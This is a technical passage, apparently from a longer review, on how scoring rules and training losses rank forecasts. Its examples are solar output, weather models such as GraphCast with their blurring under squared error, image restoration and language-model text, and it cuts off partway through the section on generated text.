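Averaged CRPS depends only on each plant's separate distribution, so no amount of data would distinguish the two forecasts.

The difference would affect the operator's profit. Suppose the operator earns 1 for each unit promised to buyers and pays a penalty of 3 for each unit not delivered. If the plants were independent, the best promise would be 10 units. Output would fall 10 units short in a quarter of the hours, for an average profit of 2.5. With linked plants, it falls short in half the hours and the same promise loses 5 on average, so an operator with the correct forecast would promise nothing.

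### A detection check with 19 known errors

The energy and variogram scores work here because there are only two plants and the error is extreme. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, tested scoring rules on many more quantities and much subtler errors. They invented the true distributions, so they knew exactly what was wrong with each faulty forecast.

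In each trial, they drew one outcome $y$ from the true distribution. They then drew $m$ samples from the true distribution and $m$ from a faulty one that differed in a single controlled way, scored each set as a forecast of $y$, and subtracted:

$$\Delta=S(y,\text{faulty})-S(y,\text{true}).$$

From 1,000 trials they estimated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of this gap. An evaluator who averages the gap over $n$ outcomes gets a number that is roughly normally distributed around $\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If the forecasts were equally good, the average would exceed $1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ only 5% of the time, so the team set the alarm there. Power is the chance that a faulty forecast sets off the alarm:

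$$\text{power}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\mu}{\sigma}-1.645\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With 30 outcomes, the number they used, 80% power requires an average gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. If a rule has only 20% power at 30 outcomes, the evaluator needs about 290 to reach 80%.

They repeated this for 19 kinds of error, with 16 to 4,096 quantities and a range of sample sizes $m$. A rule's "region of reliability" is the set of conditions under which its power reaches a chosen level.

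The five rules were CRPS, the energy score, the variogram score, the Dawid–Sebastiani score and the negative log-likelihood. The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's means and covariances. The negative log-likelihood, which is the log loss for continuous quantities, is the best possible statistic for telling two known distributions apart, but it requires a formula for the forecast's probability density, which many models don't provide. Marcotte and colleagues used it as the benchmark, making each error just large enough for the log-likelihood to have 80% power to detect it.

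In the table, a power of 0.8 means a rule matched the log-likelihood, and 0.05 means it was no better than chance. For each number of quantities, the team took the best result at any $m$, then averaged these results. They computed CRPS and the energy score in two ways each, and the table uses the better of the two. Where the table gives a range, it covers several errors of the same type.

| What was wrong with the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
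|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of one quantity | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Mean of every quantity | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Mean of exponential quantities (4 errors) | 0.70–0.77 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.34–0.69 | 0.29–0.81 |
| Spread of one quantity (2) | 0.40–0.72 | 0.11–0.28 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.30–0.53 |
| Spread of every quantity (2) | 0.52–0.57 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.31–0.64 |
| Skewness (lopsidedness) | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
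| Missing or invented correlations (6) | 0.08–0.09 | 0.11–0.27 | 0.11–0.32 | 0.29–0.52 |
| One peak instead of two, or the reverse (2) | 0.09 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.08–0.09 | 0.07–0.08 |

CRPS and the energy score were good at detecting errors in means. The variogram score was weak there but did better on spread. None of the four scores reliably detected errors in correlations. The Dawid–Sebastiani score did best, but the correlation tests all used normal distributions, for which this score is nearly the same as the log-likelihood. It also requires more samples than quantities, because otherwise the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. All four scores failed to detect errors in the number of peaks, and only CRPS had any real power to detect errors in skewness.

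CRPS and the energy score could match the log-likelihood at detecting wrong means when there were more samples than quantities, but their power fell below 20% when there were fewer.

The yardstick makes some of these failures look worse than they are, because the errors shrink as the number of quantities grows. When every pair was correlated, the missing correlation was 0.21 with 16 quantities but only 0.0012 with 4,096. Both more than double the standard deviation of the total, which the solar operator cares about, because small correlations add up across many pairs. When only neighbouring pairs were correlated, the missing correlation with 4,096 quantities was 0.02. This changes the standard deviation of the total by about 1%, so missing it would do most users no harm. The team also tried larger correlations with 16 quantities, and every rule except CRPS eventually reached full power.

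### Solar power, air pollution and electricity

For a more realistic test, the team trained a forecasting model on solar data and treated its forecast, which covered 9,864 quantities, as the truth. They used 100 samples and 30 outcomes. They then damaged the forecast in three ways and calculated how much each error would cost an operator who chooses up to 50 plants to run and promises an amount of electricity for each period.

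Shuffling each quantity's values across the samples removed the correlations but left the separate distributions intact, and reduced profit by 2.3%. CRPS had a power of 0.05, equal to the false-alarm rate, while the energy and variogram scores detected the error almost every time. Adding 0.05 to every value, when the average was about 3, reduced profit by 5.1%. CRPS had a power of 1.0 for this error, compared with less than 0.2 for the energy score and 0.05 for the variogram score. Multiplying every value by 1.05 reduced profit by 3.0%. The main text gives powers of 0.75 to 0.85 for this error, but the appendix gives 0.30 to 0.37, so it is unclear how well any of the three rules detected it.

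The energy score was worse at detecting broken correlations in two other datasets than in the solar data. Its power was 0.34 for air pollution and 0.35 for electricity use, while the variogram score's was 0.30 and 0.71. These figures are probably too high because the team used the same samples as outcomes and as forecasts, which leaves out some of the random variation. The log-likelihood had almost perfect power in every case, so the errors were also easier to detect than those in the main benchmark.

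Marcotte and colleagues found that researchers usually test forecasting models under worse conditions than these. On five of six standard datasets, researchers used only five to seven test periods, with 100 to 1,000 samples for up to 60,000 quantities. The electricity dataset has 5,790 time points, so they could run many more tests on it.

### Why proper rules rank imperfect forecasts differently

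More data makes a small error easier to detect, but proper rules can still disagree about imperfect forecasts, as the flood example showed. This is because a forecast can be good for one user and bad for another, depending on the probability at which each acts. The hospital raises an alarm at a 1% chance of pneumonia, while other users act at 20% or 60%.

For a yes-or-no event, every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of the losses of users who each act when the forecast probability exceeds their own threshold $\theta$. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) give each user a loss of $\theta$ for acting when the event does not happen, $1-\theta$ for failing to act when it does, and 0 otherwise. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss weights them by $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, so a threshold of 1% gets about 25 times as much weight as a threshold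 of 50%.

This explains why the two flood forecasters, who said 0.1% and 25% when the true chance was 10%, swapped ranks. The 0.1% forecast misleads users with thresholds between 0.1% and 10%, and the 25% forecast misleads those with thresholds between 10% and 25%. Log loss puts most weight on the low thresholds, so it ranks the 0.1% forecast last.

Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, found large reversals when they used several strictly proper rules to rank 10 volunteers who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The correlation between the Brier and log rankings was only 0.15. One volunteer came third by Brier score and last by log loss, because log loss heavily penalised a few extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. Another came sixth by Brier score but first by a rule that emphasises high probabilities. With so few people and events, another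 group could give quite different correlations, and several earlier studies found that the popular rules mostly agree, though one of them (Bickel, 2007) found that individual forecasters could still gain or lose many places when the rule changed.

Model rankings can also reverse within the energy-score family as the exponent $\beta$ changes. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compares five simple models of a sine curve, each of which predicts a single value with certainty. The score for such a forecast is the absolute error raised to the power $\beta$. One model was always 0.1 too high, and another was perfect except on a fifteenth of the range, where it was 2 too high. At $\beta=0.2$ their average scores are 0.63 and 0.08, and the second model ranks first of the five. At $\beta=2$ their scores are 0.01 and 0.27, and the second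 model falls to fourth.

They also fine-tuned copies of TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, on different scores and tested each copy on every score. Training on a score did not reliably produce the best model by that score, and the copy trained with $\beta=0.5$ was among the best at every $\beta$ they tested. This resembles the X-ray result, where training on the weighted loss gave a worse weighted loss. The experiments do not show whether the cause was the score itself or something else, such as training time or settings.

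### Three tools for comparing forecasts

A Diebold–Mariano test checks whether a difference in average score could be noise. The evaluator subtracts one forecast's score from the other's for each outcome, then divides the average difference by its standard error. If the expected scores are equal and there are many outcomes, this statistic is roughly standard normal, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. If the differences average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1, the statistic is 1.1 for 30 independent outcomes and 3.5 for 300. Scores on consecutive days are often correlated, and the standard error has to allow for that.

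A small test result does not show that two forecasts are equally good, since the test's power may be low. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) splits the score into a part for miscalibration and a part for how well the forecasts distinguish between cases. In simulations where the forecasts differed in only one part, testing that part alone detected the difference more often than a Diebold–Mariano test did. Neither test helps if the score is unsuitable. For example, averaged CRPS would show no difference between the two solar forecasts.

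Ehm and colleagues propose a plot, the Murphy diagram, to show how much a ranking of forecasts depends on the choice of score. For forecasts of a mean, they use an elementary score for each threshold $\theta$, equal to $|y-\theta|$ if $\theta$ lies between the forecast and the outcome $y$, and 0 otherwise. If an investor can pay $\theta$ for something that will bring in $y$, and buys when the forecast is above $\theta$, the score is the money lost by deciding wrongly.

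Every loss that is consistent for the mean is a weighted average of these elementary scores. The diagram plots each forecast's average elementary score against $\theta$. If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, that forecast is at least as good under every consistent loss. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights. The curves for the two flood forecasters cross at 10%.

An identification function checks a single forecast without comparing it to another. Its expected value is zero only if the forecast equals the target quantity, such as the mean or median. For the mean, the function is the forecast minus the outcome. For the median, it is 0.5 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and −0.5 otherwise. In the bus example, a forecast of 4 minutes has an average error of zero, so it passes as a mean. But four of the five waits were shorter than 4 minutes, so the median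 function averages 0.3 and the forecast fails as a median.

Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025), in *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement*, stress that such a check does not replace a loss, because several forecasts can pass while some are much more accurate than others. They also show why evaluators should run a minimiser check on familiar measures, using Willmott's index of agreement, which environmental scientists often use to judge models. If the forecast has to be one constant number, the index is best at the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. For the five buses, those forecasts are 8.6 minutes and −0.6 minutes, and the second is a time before the traveller reached the stop.

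### What later work changes

The later papers do not overturn the 2023 findings about missed errors, and mostly change how people use the scoring rules. *MVG-CRPS* (2024) proposes a training loss meant to be less sensitive to outliers than log loss. It also describes the energy score as less sensitive to errors in spread and correlation than to errors in the mean. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) still uses the older scores, reporting energy, variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores with Diebold–Mariano tests of the differences.

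It makes sense to use several scores together, because the variogram score tended to do well where CRPS and the energy score did poorly. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) fits a model of how drivers follow the car ahead twice, once by energy score and once by variogram score. It treats different parameters from the two fits as a sign that the model's correlations are probably wrong.

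Evaluators can also directly score the quantity that matters. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) proves that a proper rule stays proper if the evaluator first applies the same transformation to the forecast and the outcome, such as adding up the plants' outputs or taking their maximum. In the solar example, the CRPS of the total output is 5 for the correct forecast and 6.25 for the one that treats the plants as independent, so applying the rule to the total distinguishes two forecasts that it could not distinguish before. However, errors in different plants can cancel out in the total, so the paper recommends several simple scores, each aimed at one feature. It also suggests giving nearby pairs more weight in the variogram score, since distant pairs may add mostly noise.

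*How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* (2024) separates the two kinds of error by comparing the individual distributions first and the dependence between them second. If the individual distributions are wrong, the forecast with the correct dependence is no longer guaranteed to score better, and the comparison lost power in simulations.

Computing time can also limit the choice of scoring rule. *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems* (2024) found the full variogram score impractical for a two-day solar forecast with 300 or more sites. With 48 time steps and 200 samples, the score takes about 41 billion operations per forecast, so the evaluators calculated it on regional totals instead.

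## Weather maps: squared error and blurred forecasts

Solar power forecasts depend on weather forecasts, and neural networks now make many of the best weather forecasts. A typical network takes the current state of the atmosphere on a grid covering the Earth and predicts the state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to several days. Google DeepMind released one such network, GraphCast, in 2023. A widely used version outputs about 86 million numbers at each step, including temperatures, winds and humidity at 13 heights. Its training loss is a weighted average of the squared errors in these numbers. GraphCast and its rivals soon matched or beat the leading physics-based model for forecasts of up to ten days, but their maps were too smooth and the storms they predicted were too weak.

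### The double penalty

Suppose a storm is equally likely to drop 10 mm of rain on either of two neighbouring grid cells, leaving the other dry. The table gives the total squared error over the two cells.

| Forecast for the two cells | Loss if the storm hits the first cell | Loss if it hits the second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm and 0 mm | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0 mm and 0 mm | 100 | 100 | 100 |
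| 5 mm and 5 mm | 50 | 50 | **50** |

When a forecast puts a storm in the wrong cell of the map, squared error counts the mistake twice, once in the cell where the rain fell and once in the cell where it was forecast. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast that leaves the storm out is penalized only once. If the storm will hit one of two cells but the forecaster can't tell which, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is light rain in both, which is the average of the two possible outcomes, even though it will not happen.

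For decades the double penalty mainly complicated comparisons of physics-based forecasts. It does more harm in training because the network adjusts to it. The atmosphere is chaotic, so today's observations are consistent with many possible states a week from now. The large-scale pattern is mostly the same across these states, but the positions of fronts and storms vary. Averaging the states preserves the large-scale pattern and smooths out the fronts and storms, so the average has less contrast than any single state.

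### Measuring the blur

To measure blur, researchers split a map of the globe into waves of different lengths. A wave's wavenumber is roughly how many times it repeats around the Earth, so wavenumber 32 corresponds to about 1,250 km and wavenumber 250 to 160 km. The energy at each scale is the sum of the squared heights of its waves. A forecast is blurred if it has much less energy than the real atmosphere at short wavelengths.

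Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculate how much blur squared error favours. Suppose the real waves at some scale have height 1, the forecast waves have height $\sigma$, and the correlation between the two is $\rho$. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma=\rho$. If the correlation is 0.6, the best height is 60% of the real one, which leaves 36% of the energy. The loss is then 0.64, compared with 0.80 for waves of realistic height. When the team tracked 400 km waves during the training of a coarser GraphCast, the network first flattened them, then gradually restored some of their height as it learned to predict them.

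*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result in terms of energy. At each scale, the energy missing from the forecast with the lowest squared error equals the variance that can't be predicted from the starting conditions. In the storm example, the squared rainfall adds up to 100 on a real map and 50 on the light-rain map. The missing 50 is the total variance, 25 for each cell.

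Squared error penalizes small features most because a small shift puts them completely out of place. For a wave of height $A$ and wavenumber $\ell$ that is out of position by an angle $\Delta$, the average squared error is $A^2[1-\cos(\ell\Delta)]$. A 50 km shift produces about 1,300 times as much error at wavenumber 200 as at wavenumber 5. (Garg and colleagues give 1,600, using an approximation for small shifts.) Leaving the wave out gives an error of $A^2/2$, which is smaller once the shift exceeds a sixth of a wavelength, or 33 km for a 200 km wave and over 1,300 km for an 8,000 km wave.

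Garg and colleagues ran ten AI weather models from 30 starting dates and compared the energy in their forecasts with the energy in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that most of the models trained on. Seven of the models used squared error as their training loss. On day 1, the forecasts had about the right energy at most scales. By day 5, the energy at wavelengths of around 500 km had fallen below half the amount in ERA5, and by day 15 the shortfall had spread to wavelengths of about 1,300 km.

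They also calculated a fidelity index for the wind, equal to 1 minus half the average of $|\log_{10}(\text{forecast energy}/\text{real energy})|$ over wavenumbers 1 to 200. The last column of this table converts the index into the factor by which a model's energy was typically too high or too low on day 5.

| Model | Training loss | Fidelity index | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | CRPS with a spectral term | 0.977 | 1.1 |
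| AIFS-ENS | CRPS | 0.946 | 1.3 |
| Atlas | Diffusion | 0.938 | 1.3 |
| Aurora | Squared error | 0.798 | 2.5 |
| FuXi | Squared error | 0.693 | 4.1 |
| SFNO | Squared error | 0.679 | 4.4 |
| Pangu-Weather | Squared error | 0.663 | 4.7 |
| GraphCast | Squared error | 0.615 | 5.9 |
| AIFS | Squared error | 0.592 | 6.5 |
| FengWu | Squared error | 0.341 | 21 |

FengWu had the worst fidelity, yet it was among the three most accurate models by squared error at most forecast lengths. Ranking models by squared error can therefore be a very poor way to choose the most realistic one. GraphCast's developers knew that blurring could make their model look better, so they also compared it with other forecasts after allowing for the best amount of blur.

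The models differ in their data, design and training as well as their loss, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss. FengWu and FuXi also became unstable when run for many steps, which may explain part of their poor fidelity. Pangu-Weather had too much energy at the finest scales for one variable, which the theorem does not predict. Comparisons that change only the loss give stronger evidence against squared error.

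### Separating strength from position

Subich and colleagues, who work at Canada's environment ministry, changed GraphCast's loss and kept its design. Write $a_k$ for the overall height of the forecast waves at wavenumber $k$, $b_k$ for the height of the real ones, and $c_k$ for their coherence, which is a correlation calculated at one scale. The squared error over the whole map is exactly

$$\sum_k (a_k-b_k)^2+2a_kb_k(1-c_k).$$

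The first term measures errors in the waves' strength and the second measures errors in their position. But the second term contains $a_k$, so a network can reduce its position error by flattening its waves. The new loss removes this option:

$$\sum_k (a_k-b_k)^2+2\max(a_k^2,b_k^2)(1-c_k).$$

Flattening a wave below its real height now increases the first term and no longer reduces the second. With a coherence of 0.6 and real waves of height 1, the new loss is 0.96 for forecast waves of height 0.6 and 0.80 for waves of full height, so the full-height forecast now has the lower loss. The order also reverses for the storm. A sharp guess still has an average loss of 100, but light rain in both cells now has a loss of 150, if we count the coherence of its missing fine-scale wave as zero.

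The loss is zero only for a perfect forecast, and it has no settings to tune. The team started from the public version of GraphCast and trained it further on data from 2016 to 2021, first on single six-hour steps and then on forecasts of up to three days. This took 26.2 GPU-days, while training a model of this size from scratch takes about a GPU-year. They tested the retrained model on data from 2022.

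The best-known result is an improvement in "effective resolution" from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures use different definitions. The first is the wavelength at which the original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of their energy. The retrained model never loses energy in that way at fine scales, and its figure is the approximate wavelength below which its longer forecasts have too much energy. The blur shrank a great deal, but the ratio of the two figures, about eight, doesn't measure by how much.

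A network could get the right amount of energy by adding random noise, so matching the energy is not enough either. Tropical cyclones provide a better test, because people care about their strength and the loss did not measure it separately. Over the summer of 2022, the original model's cyclones were too weak, especially in longer forecasts. The retrained model's cyclones were about as strong as those in the weather analyses that supplied its starting conditions, although the cyclones in those analyses are also slightly too weak. Both models predicted the cyclones' paths equally well, because large-scale winds steer them. The retrained model also predicted strong winds at North American weather stations more realistically.

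Rainfall predictions improved only slightly in long forecasts and got worse in short ones. Subich and colleagues explain that rainfall is poorly suited to being split into waves because it is patchy and never negative.

To check that the gains didn't come from the extra training itself, they repeated that training with ordinary squared error and with absolute error. For each version, they grouped nine forecasts of the same moment, started 12 hours apart, and scored the group by CRPS. Here are the scores for forecasts made an average of five days ahead, where lower is better.

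| Version | Geopotential at 500 hPa (m²/s²) | Temperature at 850 hPa (K) | Humidity at 700 hPa (g/kg) | West–east wind at 850 hPa (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GraphCast | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| More training, squared error | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| More training, absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | **0.499** | **1.313** |
| More training, new loss | **80.5** | **0.653** | 0.510 | 1.341 |

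More training with squared error accounts for part of the improvement. Absolute error had the best CRPS in 8 of the 12 reported combinations of variable and forecast length, and the new loss had the best in the other 4. But only the new loss produced sharp maps. Absolute error gave slightly more detail than squared error at scales between 250 and 1,250 km but still blurred the finest scales.

Absolute error doesn't fix the blur, because the forecast that minimizes it is the median. If the storm is equally likely to hit any of three cells, each cell has a two-thirds chance of staying dry, so the median forecast is no rain anywhere. The sum of absolute errors averages 10 for this empty map and 13.3 for a sharp guess that puts the storm in one cell.

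The average of the nine sharper forecasts was about as accurate as before. For a single forecast, the formula in the previous subsection gives an estimate, assuming that the new loss leaves the correlation unchanged. With waves of full height, the squared error rises from $1-\rho^2$ to $2(1-\rho)$, which is a 25% increase when the correlation is 0.6 and doubles the error when there is no correlation.

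*FastNet* (2025) describes another model trained with several changes to the loss. Together, the changes reduced artefacts and made strong winds more realistic. The model's squared error was still lower than that of the UK Met Office's physics-based global model for most variables up to seven days ahead. Sharper AI forecasts can therefore remain competitive, but comparison with a physics-based model doesn't show how much the changes raised the model's squared error.

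### Training on many possible futures

A network can also produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each show one possible future. It receives random numbers along with the current weather, so each run gives a different map. Engineers can train it by calculating CRPS at every grid point and averaging over the map. Because CRPS rewards spread among the forecasts, they don't all converge on the mean.

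However, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, point out that this average is not strictly proper for the map as a whole. As with the two solar plants, it does not depend on which values occur together, so half of an ensemble's maps could show either two storms or none without worsening its score.

In practice, models trained this way tend to have too little energy at fine scales. Kossaifi and colleagues at NVIDIA therefore add a spectral term, which applies CRPS to the heights of the waves but not their positions. Garg and colleagues attribute the good fidelity of FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS to CRPS, but they may overstate its role. FourCastNet 3 also has a spectral term, and the AIFS-ENS developers have used other methods to control fine detail.

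Engineers train diffusion models by adding noise to real weather maps and teaching the network to remove it. To make a forecast, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. The training loss is usually squared error again, so at each step the network estimates the average of the clean maps that fit the noisy one. This average is blurred at first, but fewer maps fit as the noise falls, and the process ends with a single sharp map. The same loss that blurs direct forecasts can therefore produce realistic ones when engineers use it to train a network to remove noise.

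Kossaifi and colleagues trained the same basic network in three ways: with CRPS plus the spectral term, as a diffusion model, and with stochastic interpolants, a related method. They compared 56-member ensembles from 28 starting dates in 2020 with GenCast, a strong diffusion model from Google DeepMind. The interpolant version was more accurate than GenCast for about the first week. The diffusion version matched GenCast except on geopotential at 500 hPa, where it was worse. The CRPS version was worse than GenCast for the first two days and better around days 8 to 10, and its ensemble members were too similar to one another.

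The methods differ far more in speed. On one GPU, a six-hour step took 3.3 seconds with CRPS, 88 with diffusion and 94 with interpolants. A 15-day forecast has 60 steps, so it would take about 3 minutes with CRPS and an hour and a half with the others. GenCast needs 140 seconds per step but takes 12-hour steps, so the same forecast would take about 70 minutes. Training the diffusion model with a wide range of noise improved forecasts for the first week but often made later ones worse, so the team gave up some short-range accuracy to keep the longer forecasts stable.

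Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, ran a more controlled comparison using the AIFS ensemble model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They first trained it separately with three losses: CRPS, an energy score for the whole map, and an energy score for small neighbourhoods of grid points. A neighbourhood score doesn't penalise errors in how distant places vary together, so they added a small amount of the whole-map score to it, which makes the combination strictly proper. Accuracy was similar for all three, though the neighbourhood score did slightly better in the tropics and the whole-map score slightly worse.

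They then trained smaller models with 12 losses and looked at the energy at each scale. Plain CRPS and the whole-map energy score both controlled fine detail poorly. This fits the detection checks by Marcotte and colleagues, in which both scores usually missed errors in correlations. Every loss that treated scales separately did better, whether it scored the waves directly or split the map into bands by smoothing it over distances of 100 to 800 km.

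The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the method. Adding an unweighted spectral term helped less than adding weighted ones, probably because the atmosphere has far less energy at small scales. Over much of the range, energy falls with the cube of the wavenumber, so waves a tenth as long have about a thousandth of the energy, and omitting them barely changes an unweighted loss.

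Lang and colleagues chose their weights roughly, and they caution that larger models or longer training might reduce the differences. They compared accuracy for only the first three losses, so we don't know how the spectral terms affect accuracy. Still, the operational AIFS ensemble now uses a loss that scores several scales separately.

A forecast can have the right energy at each scale and still be physically unrealistic. Garg and colleagues also scored the forecasts on four physical relationships, such as whether the winds match the pressure pattern. The real atmosphere scores about 0.55, so a higher score isn't necessarily better. Models with better spectral fidelity tended to score lower (correlation −0.86). On day 5, FengWu scored 0.67, which suggests its blurred weather was too orderly, while FourCastNet 3 scored a realistic 0.54. The diffusion model Atlas has a more serious problem,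 since its score fell to 0.40 by day 15.

Sharp models can also miss extremes. In forecasts of the February 2021 freeze in Texas, all ten models underestimated the most unusual cold. FourCastNet 3, which had the best fidelity, was among the worst. Its error grew by more than half a standard deviation for each additional standard deviation of cold.

Elberkennou, Demler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Every Fixed Metric Has a Blind Spot* that any measure chosen in advance will miss some kinds of fault. They instead train a separate network to tell forecasts from real weather, and use its output as a realism score. Forecasts became less realistic as they extended further ahead, and physics-based models generally scored better than AI models.

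### The perception-distortion tradeoff

The same problem appears when software restores damaged images. Many sharp photographs shrink to the same small photograph, so software that enlarges it has to choose among them. Their average gives the lowest expected squared error, but it is blurred.

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this problem extends to other measures of similarity, although researchers had long hoped that a better measure would solve it. They define *distortion* as the average difference between restored images and their originals. *Perceptual quality* is how closely the restored images as a group match the statistics of real images, whether or not each one resembles its own original. It is perfect when even an ideal judge could do no better than chance at telling restored images from real ones.

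Loosening the limit on distortion never worsens the best perceptual quality that any method can achieve, since every method allowed before is still allowed. The curve of the lowest achievable mismatch against the distortion limit is also convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line between two of its points. This is because choosing at random between two methods for each image gives the average of their distortions and, for the usual measures of realism, a mismatch no worse than the average of theirs.

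This alone doesn't show that the two goals conflict, because the curve could be flat. Another of their theorems shows the conflict. Suppose the damage destroys information and a distortion measure has a single best restoration method. Even if that method produces realistic images in one situation, an arbitrarily small change can make them unrealistic. So minimizing such a measure can't guarantee realistic results across different images and kinds of damage.

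Choosing the single most likely image doesn't avoid the problem either. Blau and Michaeli added noise to a set of handwritten digits and some blank images. As the noise increased, the most likely original was more often a blank, like the empty map that absolute error favours for the storm.

Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the lowest possible squared error. One way to achieve it is to pick an image at random from those that could have been the original, according to their probabilities. In the storm example, this means picking one of the two cells at random, which gives an average squared error of 100 instead of 50.

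*A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) worked out the full curve for squared error, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives as

$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2.$$

Here $P$ is the distance between the restored images and real ones as groups, with 0 meaning a perfect match. $D^*$ is the lowest possible squared error, and $P^*$ is the distance at that point. Because of the square, the first improvements in realism add little squared error. A forecast of 7.5 mm in one storm cell and 2.5 mm in the other, with the wetter cell chosen at random, closes half the distance to real weather. Its squared error is 62.5, which is only a quarter of the way from the minimum to the error of a fully realistic forecast.

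Blau and Michaeli compared 16 methods for enlarging photographs, using six measures of distortion. No method had both very low distortion and very high realism. Among the best methods, those that produced more realistic images had higher distortion by every measure, including those designed to match human judgement. The most realistic method had a root-mean-square error about 1.4 times the lowest, which is about double the squared error. Methods that are not yet near this limit on combining low distortion with realism can still improve in both respects at once, so low distortion can be a useful guide until methods become good. Blau and Michaeli recommend measuring both properties.

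*Expectations vs. Realities* (2026) proves a similar result for forecasts that give one value for each future time. The conflict grows with uncertainty, which is consistent with weather maps being more blurred the further ahead they forecast.

### When the average is the right forecast

Squared error gives some users what they need. An insurer that pays a fixed amount for every millimetre of rain in the first cell should expect to pay for 5 mm, but a sharp map would show either 10 mm or nothing. Blau and Michaeli mention medical imaging as a field where low distortion may matter more than realism. A doctor could mistake a sharp but invented detail for something in the patient's body.

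A blurred map also shows some of the forecast's uncertainty, because features fade where the possible futures differ. A single sharp map can make a day-10 forecast look as certain as a day-1 forecast.

But the average doesn't help a forecaster who must issue a flood warning when rainfall reaches 8 mm, because the light-rain map stays below that level everywhere, even though each cell has a 50% chance of exceeding it. A good ensemble serves both users, since the insurer can average its maps and the flood forecaster can count how many exceed 8 mm. If the maps are independent draws from the true range of futures, averaging $M$ of them gives an expected squared error only a fraction $1/M$ above the minimum, which is less than 2% for 56 maps. The drawback is then mostly the extra computing time, and only someone who must rely on a single map has to choose between the most accurate one and a realistic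 one.

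## Generated text: low next-token loss and poor writing

A language model can predict human writing well and still write badly, because next-token training scores its predictions only on text that people wrote. Training never scores the text that the model generates, which is what users read. To generate text, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The result is therefore one possible output, not an average of many like a blurred weather map.

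### Noise 99 times in 100

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, gave an extreme example with models of images, and the same argument works for documents. Take a model that writes well and gives a document $y$ the probability $p(y)$. Now build a second model that uses the good one for 1 document in 100 and produces random tokens, with probability $q(y)$, for the other 99. Its loss on a document is

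$$-\ln\big[0.01\,p(y)+0.99\,q(y)\big]\;\le\;-\ln p(y)+\ln 100 .$$

The second model's loss on a document is higher by at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). For a document of 1,000 tokens, the increase is less than 0.005 nats per token, which raises the perplexity by less than half a percent, although 99% of what the model writes is noise.

A model can also write well and have a high loss. One that recites documents from its training data produces good prose, but it assigns almost no probability to new documents, so its held-out loss is very high.

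Theis and colleagues also point out that the noisy model would still work well on many tasks, because real data at the start makes it rely on its good part rather than the noise. Suppose the good part gives each human token a probability of 5%, and the noise gives all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary an equal chance. Each human token in a prompt then multiplies the odds in favour of the good part by 2,500, so a single token moves them from 99 to 1 against to about 25 to 1 in favour. Someone who typed a question would therefore probably get a good answer.

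A fault that can occur at any token is harder to avoid. If a model draws from the right distribution 99% of the time and picks a random token otherwise, its loss rises by at most 0.01 per token. But its chance of writing 1,000 tokens without a random one is about 1 in 23,000. After a random token, the rest of the document depends on how well the model recovers. Training gives it few examples of recovery, because the preceding text in training always came from a person.

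### The most probable text is not typical

Searching for the most probable text is one way to try to avoid strange tokens, but the most probable text can be atypical. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable run of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is likelier on every flip. This run is about 11 million times as probable as any particular run of 60 heads and 40 tails, but there are about $1.4\times10^{28}$ runs with 60 heads and only one with 100. The number of heads will be between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time, and 100 heads will almost never occur.

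*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) uses a similar coin to explain the typical set, a huge collection of outcomes that are each modestly probable and together hold nearly all the probability. The log loss of a typical run is close to the coin's entropy, which is the average log loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The entropy here is 0.67 nats per flip, while the all-heads run has a loss of only 0.51. An unusually low loss can therefore indicate that a text is unlike what people write.

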